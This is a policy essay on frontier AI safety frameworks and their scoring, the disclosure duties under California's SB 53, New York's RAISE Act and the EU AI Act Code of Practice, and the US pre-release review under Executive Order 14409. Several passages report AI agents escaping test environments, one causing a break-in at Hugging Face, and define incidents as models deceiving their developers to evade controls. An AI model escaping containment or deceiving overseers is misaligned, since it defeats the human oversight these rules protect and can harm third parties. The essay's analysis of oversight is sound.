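The researchers first published it in December 2025. They scored only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because a framework is a commitment about the future, while a system card may describe something a company did once. They gave each company a score on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. They gave more credit for saying a company "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores.

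The weights reflect the researchers' judgement, and others could reasonably choose different ones. SaferAI had also helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

Four of the criteria are especially relevant to outsiders trying to follow a release decision. The table gives the scores for five companies.

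| Company | Promises to publish information about risks | Describes its governance publicly | Has a procedure for deciding whether to proceed | Would halt if safeguards fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 90% | 75% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 75% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 50% or more | 25% or less |

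Anthropic's scores are for the version of May 2025, before the rewrite of February 2026.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on decision procedures, although the median over all criteria was 18%. This is probably because a company can describe the steps of a decision without committing itself to any outcome. For example, OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. A reader can therefore know which committee will meet and which reports it will receive, but still have little idea what it will decide.

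The column on halting has a similar problem, because equal scores can stand for quite different promises. OpenAI earned its 50% by committing to halt further development at the Critical threshold, but it did not commit to withdrawing a model already in use. xAI's framework earned the same score with the much weaker statement that the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

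All twelve companies scored 0% on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The public mostly learns about these evaluators' work from the companies' summaries, so the lack of this commitment affects how much readers can rely on them.

Demanding criteria probably don't fully explain the low scores. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so most developers could probably promise more on governance by copying existing practices. Stelling and colleagues caution, however, that some of the best provisions come from companies behind the frontier, which may find ambitious promises easier to publish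 because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### OpenAI's promise and the Astra card

OpenAI has promised more than SB 53 requires. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company commits to publishing, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, "our reasoning for the deployment decision", and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, is a fair test of whether OpenAI keeps that promise.

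On testing, OpenAI kept it well, since the card gives detailed results and includes some that were unwelcome to the company.

OpenAI only partly kept its commitment on reasoning. The card gives some of the reasoning in its summary of the Safeguards Report, but it leaves out how OpenAI got from the cyber evidence to its conclusion about the Critical threshold, the limit on how far monitoring may decline, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

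Nobody outside OpenAI can test its promise about decisive context, because only the people who made the decision know what was decisive. A full decision record would let a reader compare the promise with the actual deciding factors. OpenAI could also reply, correctly, that it never promised a particular amount of reasoning, which would make a breach very hard to prove.

OpenAI has sometimes disclosed more than it promised to. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in the framework to alert anyone when a model reached Critical, yet in August 2026 OpenAI publicly warned that it could not rule this out for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning covers only deployments, so it did not require the company to explain why it shelved Astra, but the company gave some reasons anyway. Both disclosures count in OpenAI's favour, but outsiders can't rely on it to do the same next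 time.

If this promise is part of the framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53, it may now have legal force, because the company must comply with that framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A court would have to decide how much reasoning is enough, and the promise offers very little guidance on that.

### Changes that outsiders noticed

Publication has been more useful for spotting missing documents and weaker promises than for judging individual releases. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could point to the breach because the commitment was public. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit. These promises were voluntary,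 and a company that broke them faced some criticism at most. Today, a large frontier developer that released a new model without a report would break California law.

xAI's framework also changed around that time. A draft from February 2025 included specific capability thresholds, and the final version in August did not. Grok 4, released between the two, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and a company is entitled to revise a draft. But an outsider who had planned to hold the company to those thresholds no longer could. The August version also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards, and a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI "may" do so.

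Google DeepMind made comparable changes between the second and third versions of its framework. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates". The newer version also replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They add that a company might simplify its public text while making its internal process stricter. Readers can't tell whether this has happened, which is a good reason to require an explanation.

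Anthropic released the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the change. Stelling and colleagues treat this as evidence that companies can be open about revising their frameworks. The explanation made the change easier to judge, but people who had relied on the commitment still lost it.

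The May 2025 version of the old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small in that case. The company would then have acknowledged the overall risk and made a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The promise that the February rewrite removed therefore had a large exception, which a careful reader could have found beforehand.

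Anthropic also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, the fuller promises in the policy may never have had legal force, and the duty to justify changes may not have applied to the policy's February rewrite. Any developer could similarly keep its more ambitious commitments out of the document that carries penalties.

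### Whether a company can bind itself

Does a published criterion bind a company that can change it?

Developers have good reasons to want the freedom to change their criteria. Nobody yet knows which tests of a frontier model are the right ones. OpenAI built a second cyber test for Astra because material from the first might have been in the training data, and a rule tying the release to the original score would have committed the company to a test it no longer trusted. Rigid commitments may also distort risk assessment, presumably because staff who know that a certain result will halt the project have a motive not to find it.

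The other part of the defence is competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. If the careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the dangerous model still arrives, and the people who worried about it lose some of their influence. This argument is serious, and it applies most strongly to a promise to pause unilaterally.

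The competitive argument can justify almost any reduction in safeguards. If each company may lower its standards to match the least careful competitor, one company's decision can lower standards across the industry. The argument is also a weak justification for many of the changes outsiders noticed. A company doesn't fall behind by naming the committee that approves its releases, and a model card costs very little compared with training the model.

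SB 53 leaves companies nearly all of this freedom. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers, though several violations could add up. More importantly, a company that finds a criterion inconvenient can avoid the fine by rewriting it and publishing a justification, which doesn't have to satisfy anyone. Until then, the company must follow the criterion. In practice the act mainly stops a company from announcing one set of rules and secretly following another. That is valuable, since Google DeepMind's changes, if they were material and the act applied to them, would now need a published justification.

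The penalty may also make frameworks vaguer. A company can break a promise to stop training at a certain threshold, but it can hardly break a statement that it may consider stopping, so its lawyers may prefer the second wording. New York's requirement for detail encourages companies to be more specific. Comparing frameworks from before and after January 2027 could show which effect is stronger.

Published criteria would be much more binding if a looser version applied only to models whose testing had not yet begun. A company could still change its criteria at any time as it learned from experience, but it couldn't relax a threshold after seeing that a finished model had crossed it. This rule would sometimes delay a model because of a mistaken threshold. A company could apply for an exception, but someone outside the company would need the authority to grant it.

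California may go further and set the minimum criteria itself. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would need enough expertise to write standards that developers could not meet through paperwork alone. If the state adopted the recommendations, companies could no longer change the minimum criteria, though they could still revise any rules they had added themselves.

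## What a regulator can see and ask

Companies leave much of their reasoning out of the documents they publish, but some laws require them to show part of it to a public authority in confidence. In the European Union, this includes their justification for releasing a model. California and New York receive much less, mainly incident reports.

### What the European AI Office receives

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises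 them.

The act states these duties briefly, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail what a developer should send to the AI Office and when. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and says xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

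A signatory must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include measurable risk tiers, a justification for them, and a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must also state whether outsiders such as governments influence the decision to go ahead. If the company changes the framework, it must send the office the new version and its reasons within five business days. California allows a company 30 days to publish a material change.

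The model report is the more important document for any one release. In it, the company must give a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it left for errors in its tests and safeguards. It must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it made the release decision and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

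This is close to a full decision record. A report like this for Astra would have to cover much of what OpenAI left out of the system card, probably including how far the monitors' reliability could decline before the company's argument failed. But the Code doesn't require a company to record objections its leaders overruled, so the AI Office could read a complete report and never learn that the head of a safety team had opposed the release.

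The company's report must also contain all test results relevant to understanding the risks, along with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling prevents the company from choosing flattering examples, but five is very few. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of five samples will show it (0.9⁵), compared with about 0.5% for fifty samples. The AI Office can request more samples, and the company must include any single run that materially affects its understanding of a risk.

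The timing is the weakest part, because the model report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, so the office may not receive it until launch day. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to include the justification but not the test results, so the office could wait up to three weeks after launch for most of the evidence.

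The public receives a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may remove details from it that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A company may redact the AI Office's copy of a model report only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter a great deal for American companies, because a US secrecy order might cover the findings on cyber capability that European officials most need to read.

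### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

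The Commission used its power to request information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one on training data and copyright and the other on safety, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. More than thirty companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. He adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had taken a very cooperative approach until then.

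If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, though it is still building up the means to do so. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is setting up its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases".

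On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

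The replies arrived on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission expected to open a formal investigation in December or January. The Commission had not announced an investigation or fined anyone.

People also disagree about whether the act covers a model that a company is still testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the AI Office has no authority over a test until it has gone wrong. The Code is broader, since its signatories promise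 to manage risks throughout development.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California and New York don't receive anything like the model report. Brookings explains that SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers also send both states regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

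Developers send their New York reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). A developer can instead follow a federal reporting rule that the New York regulator has accepted as equivalent. Cooley notes that the developer must then send New York a copy of each federal report when it files that report.

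The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. According to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's definition includes four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm on the scale of the act's catastrophic risks
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
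- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls outside an evaluation, in a way that increases catastrophic risk

California's definition is very similar, so it is doubtful that a developer would have to tell either state about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. That break-in apparently injured nobody, caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, and began during an evaluation. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception outside the evaluation once they had left the test environment. The European Code is much clearer. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and requires a first report within five days.

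The company must also include more information in a European report, describing the chain of events, the model's part in it and the response, and later adding an analysis of the root cause. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If a safeguard failed, the regulator should be able to learn from the root cause analysis whether the company had relied on that safeguard when it decided to release the model.

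The public can't obtain the state reports through records requests. The digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* confirms that incident reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, and Bot Mutiny reports an equivalent exemption in New York. California's governor and legislators may see the reports, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). Some readers therefore answer to voters, but legislators have limited means of judging a redacted report.

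An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have given the state's homeland security division and Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final act follows California in letting developers keep the unredacted version to themselves. This seems worse to me, because the usual reasons for redaction are much weaker when the only other readers are state officials.

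### Sharing reports between states

The other forty-eight states will not receive these filings from California's or New York's offices, although a frontier model's failure could harm people in any of them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) argues that New York could securely share its confidential reports with other states through a common platform that financial regulators already use. New York wouldn't need a new law because its AI office is inside its financial regulator. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public versions.

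Other states would get a warning they would otherwise lack. California would be warned sooner, because a developer has to report to New York within 72 hours but usually has 15 days to report to California. Officials could also compare what a company told each state, and a discrepancy would be a good reason to question the company.

The main drawback is that more readers make a leak more likely. Suppose again that each reader has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a report. The chance of at least one leak would be 39% with two readers in each of the fifty states, 92% with ten in each state, and about 6% with four in each of three states. It would therefore make sense to start with the few states that have staff who can use the reports, and to send the others a short warning without technical details.

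Public-records law also complicates sharing between states. New York's exemption protects records New York holds, so another state that received a copy would probably need its own exemption. Without one, a journalist there might be able to obtain records that a journalist in Albany could not. An existing platform may already have agreements that deal with this for banking records, but someone would need to check whether they also cover AI.

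### Receiving, questioning and approving

Receiving a developer's safety report, questioning the developer about it and approving the deployment decision are separate powers, and no authority in the table has all three. A company's announcement that it gave a regulator its report before launch can be true even if the regulator never read it, but many people will take it to mean that the regulator read the report and was satisfied.

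| Authority | Receives | Can question the developer | Can approve or stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and its AI Office | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Yes, and it can evaluate the model | No approval beforehand; it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | SB 53 gives it no general power to demand answers | No |
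| California's Attorney General | Reports from employees | Mainly through legal action | No, but can sue for penalties |
| New York's DIGIT office | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, disclosure statements | Probably, under the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers | No |

The table leaves out the federal review under Executive Order 14409 and the emergency orders that the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow.

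A regulator gains more than one might expect from being able to ask questions as well as receive filings, because whoever writes a filing decides what to emphasise and what to mention only briefly. Under the Code, the AI Office can request detailed descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards, which the company must keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It can also request the key decisions in the company's risk assessment. These decisions may be the most useful item, because they could let officials ask about the objections missing from the model report.

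The position is less settled in New York. The RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps write a rule that requires developers to answer its questions. The law firm also warns that both states' laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

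If a regulator also had to approve each release, it would have the evidence before any harm occurred, and the company would have to persuade someone who gains nothing from the launch. But there is no agreed standard for granting approval. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models, and existing risk-management standards were mostly written for narrower systems. An official would often have to either accept the company's judgement or guess. The official would also have a reason to defend an approval if something went wrong.

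A more modest change would make the model report due two weeks before launch, as the framework already is. The AI Office could then ask questions while the company could still change its plans, and the Office would not have to certify that the model was safe. This would delay some releases by up to two weeks, which seems worth accepting because companies have to write the justification anyway and should finish it before deciding whether to launch.

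### Whether one confidential reader is enough

The case for relying on a regulator is strong. A few officials can read details that would be dangerous to publish, they work for a government that voters can remove, and they can impose penalties. If they did their job well, the public would need to see very little of the analysis.

Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon are the best evidence against relying on confidential filings alone. The Commission had broader legal rights to information than any American state, and it still learned of some incidents from newspapers. The companies may not have been hiding anything, since she said they sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A confidential filing can't include what the company doesn't know. Outsiders, such as the victims of an attack, may know something that neither the company nor the regulator does, but they need enough public information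 to recognise that it matters.

The number of staff a regulator needs is hard to estimate, except roughly. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. If five developers each released four models a year and every model needed a review of that size, the reviews would take 550 person-weeks a year, the work of about twelve people. A model report covers several kinds of risk, so the real figure might be several times higher. Paying even fifty or sixty reviewers would cost very little compared with the size of the industry, but finding that many people who could do the work well would be much harder.

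European officials can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. New York's financial regulator has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. The state is also opening a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These are promising starts, but experience with bank security doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

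Few people are qualified for this work, and they move between the companies and the authorities. For example, *Trust but Verify* is a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 that Scott Singer led. One member of its writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't suggest that anyone acted improperly, and a regulator that refused to hire from this group would know much less. But even without misconduct, a regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to share the outlook of the companies it supervises. An official who expects to work for a developer in two years may give it the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and nobody outside can see those cases when the filings are confidential.

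Governments can also put pressure on a regulator. KultureGeek notes that Donald Trump regularly accuses the European Union of targeting American technology companies, and that an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension. The Commission might drop a justified inquiry for trade reasons. If it had named the companies and published its questions, critics could at least ask why it had stopped.

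The public often can't tell whether an authority has read a filing, or even whether one was due. The Commission declined to name the companies that received its August requests because these were "simple requests for information" (translated from the Italian quotation in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). The Commission also wouldn't comment on which model versions were available in the European Union, according to Cornelißen. Without that information, outsiders can't work out which model reports the AI Office should have received, or when.

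Regulators report some of their work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes how, in November, the AI Office updated the act's Advisory Forum, which includes members from civil society and business, on its enforcement work. New York's office will publish annual reports on AI safety from 2028, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. But an annual report comes too late for anyone who wants to know about a model that has just been released.

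A public log would be a much better remedy and would take little work to keep. For each model, the authority could list the date it received the report, the date someone finished reading it, whether it asked questions, and whether the company answered them. None of these entries would help an attacker. The log wouldn't show whether officials had read the reports carefully, but twenty reports with no questions about any of them would be a fairly clear sign that they hadn't.

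### Whistleblowers as a check on the filings

A company's staff can often spot omissions that are hard to see for an official who reads only what the company sends. Their reports are especially important under California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The organisation campaigns for stronger rules, but its description of the act is fair.

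CalMatters reports that California protects employees who report violations and exempts their incident reports from public-records requests. The exemption should make it harder for a company to identify who made a report. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The European Union's general whistleblower law applies separately.

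The Code itself is less strict on this point. Its signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the examples include telling staff about whistleblower protections every year and not punishing people who give information to the authorities. Because these are only examples, a company could fall short on one and argue that its culture was healthy overall.

These channels work only if employees know what the company has filed. An engineer may know that a safeguard failed in testing, but she can't report a false statement about it in a document she has never seen. Companies could fix this by letting the staff who tested a model read the confidential report before it goes to the regulator. More readers would add some risk of a leak, though most of these staff would already know the dangerous details. Staff would also have to believe that reporting was safe, and the dismissals at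 OpenAI, whatever the truth about them, have probably made that harder.

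## Government review by criteria that are themselves secret

European officials read developers' files in private, but the rules they apply are public. In 2026, the US federal government examined unreleased models under rules that it also kept private, so the public had to trust the reviewer without knowing the criteria.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to develop classified tests of how well an AI model can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model meets that threshold.

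The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may then have the model to themselves.

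Formally, the review gives the government no power to stop a release. Trump wrote into the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A company that declines to take part breaks no rule. But the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that takes part has no claim under it if the review goes badly.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would apparently fall outside it.

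### Seven unpublished pages

The agencies met their deadline. On 4 August, officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone beyond a select group of companies. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

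Outsiders know a little about the framework's contents because people briefed on the White House meetings spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief by a nonprofit that sued for the records, summarises that reporting. The framework applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and apparently defines neither part of that test clearly. During the government's 30 days, the company would restrict its own employees' access to the model, hold it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. If this is accurate, a company that volunteers for the review also makes a large concession by giving up much of its internal use of the model for a month.

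Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, sued on 1 September, and narrowed its request in the middle of that month. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. It lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

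- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal and says it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

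One ground for withholding the framework is an exemption for properly classified information. But in August an unnamed White House official had defended the decision not to publish it by telling Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking loosely. Either way, as Protect Democracy points out, the order calls for only the benchmarking process to be classified.

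### Two restrictions and a halt to publication

The government began restricting models well before finishing the framework. On 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, so Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau later allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. This account comes from Protect Democracy, which is a party to a lawsuit but cites press reports and another company's court complaint for the main facts. Protect Democracy also says the government had never used export controls this way before.

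OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to partners that the government had vetted. The government issued no public order. The restricted rollout lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026). The earliest of the 28 withheld messages dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before the date on the framework.

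The third episode concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department. By May it had agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally.

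The pause lasted at least three months after the framework was completed. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that politicians could now alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

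Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) wrote to Cairncross in June that the centre had published serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which helped American businesses avoid them. In the same letter, Budd supported the NSA's new role and asked only that the centre keep working alongside it and publish where possible. The request seems reasonable, since the centre had been publishing such work for at least nine months without obvious harm to security.

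### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes judging any such review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What De Mooy asks for |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, standard of evidence and process, so that a developer can predict a review before training ends |
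| How long can a review last? | A fixed maximum, with release by default when time runs out, and written reasons for the outcome |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for eligibility, and clarity about who decides |
| How can a developer appeal? | Notice of the evidence and reasoning, a path out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews, their length and their outcomes, summaries for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction |

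The public knows that the test for which models are covered concerns cyber abilities and that the NSA's director applies it. A developer can ask and be told whether its own model is covered, which helps, but it can't plan around a threshold it has never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes.

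*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering including open models. The exemption is odd on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Officials may have a good reason for it, such as the difficulty of reviewing foreign models or a wish not to burden smaller developers. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether officials weighed the risk.

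The order allows the government up to 30 days to inspect a model, but De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 rollout left it unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension, and what happens when they end. The period reserved for trusted partners is also open-ended. If the government inspected a model for 30 days and then persuaded the developer to restrict it to partners for another 90, the public would wait four months without anyone having exceeded the order's limit.

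De Mooy's third question matters most to everyone who isn't a developer. In early August, roughly 100 organisations had early access, and the government had not published their names or the criteria for joining them. An organisation with early access to a strong cyber model can find and fix its own flaws before attackers get similar tools, and it also gets a head start on competitors. The government says it is withholding the names because it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. This suggests that organisations get early access by already being a developer's customer. Elsewhere in the order, Trump says agencies should help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. These are probably among the least likely to have a large contract with OpenAI or Anthropic.

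Publishing the partners' names would tell attackers where to look for an unreleased model, which is a fair argument for keeping the names secret. That argument doesn't apply to the criteria or to a count of partners by sector. If the government published that 60 of the 100 partners were technology companies and two were hospitals, it would show Congress whether the scheme was serving its purpose without telling attackers anything useful. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the testing centre's parent body, to publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs.

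The record is worst on appeals. Anthropic had ninety minutes, which left little time to get legal help. In theory a developer can refuse to join the review, but the June suspension showed developers that the government was willing to use other powers. De Mooy thinks companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. That may go too far, since the one known suspension lasted less than three weeks and came before the framework. But developers deciding whether the scheme is really voluntary will consider what happened to Anthropic as well as the disclaimer in the order.

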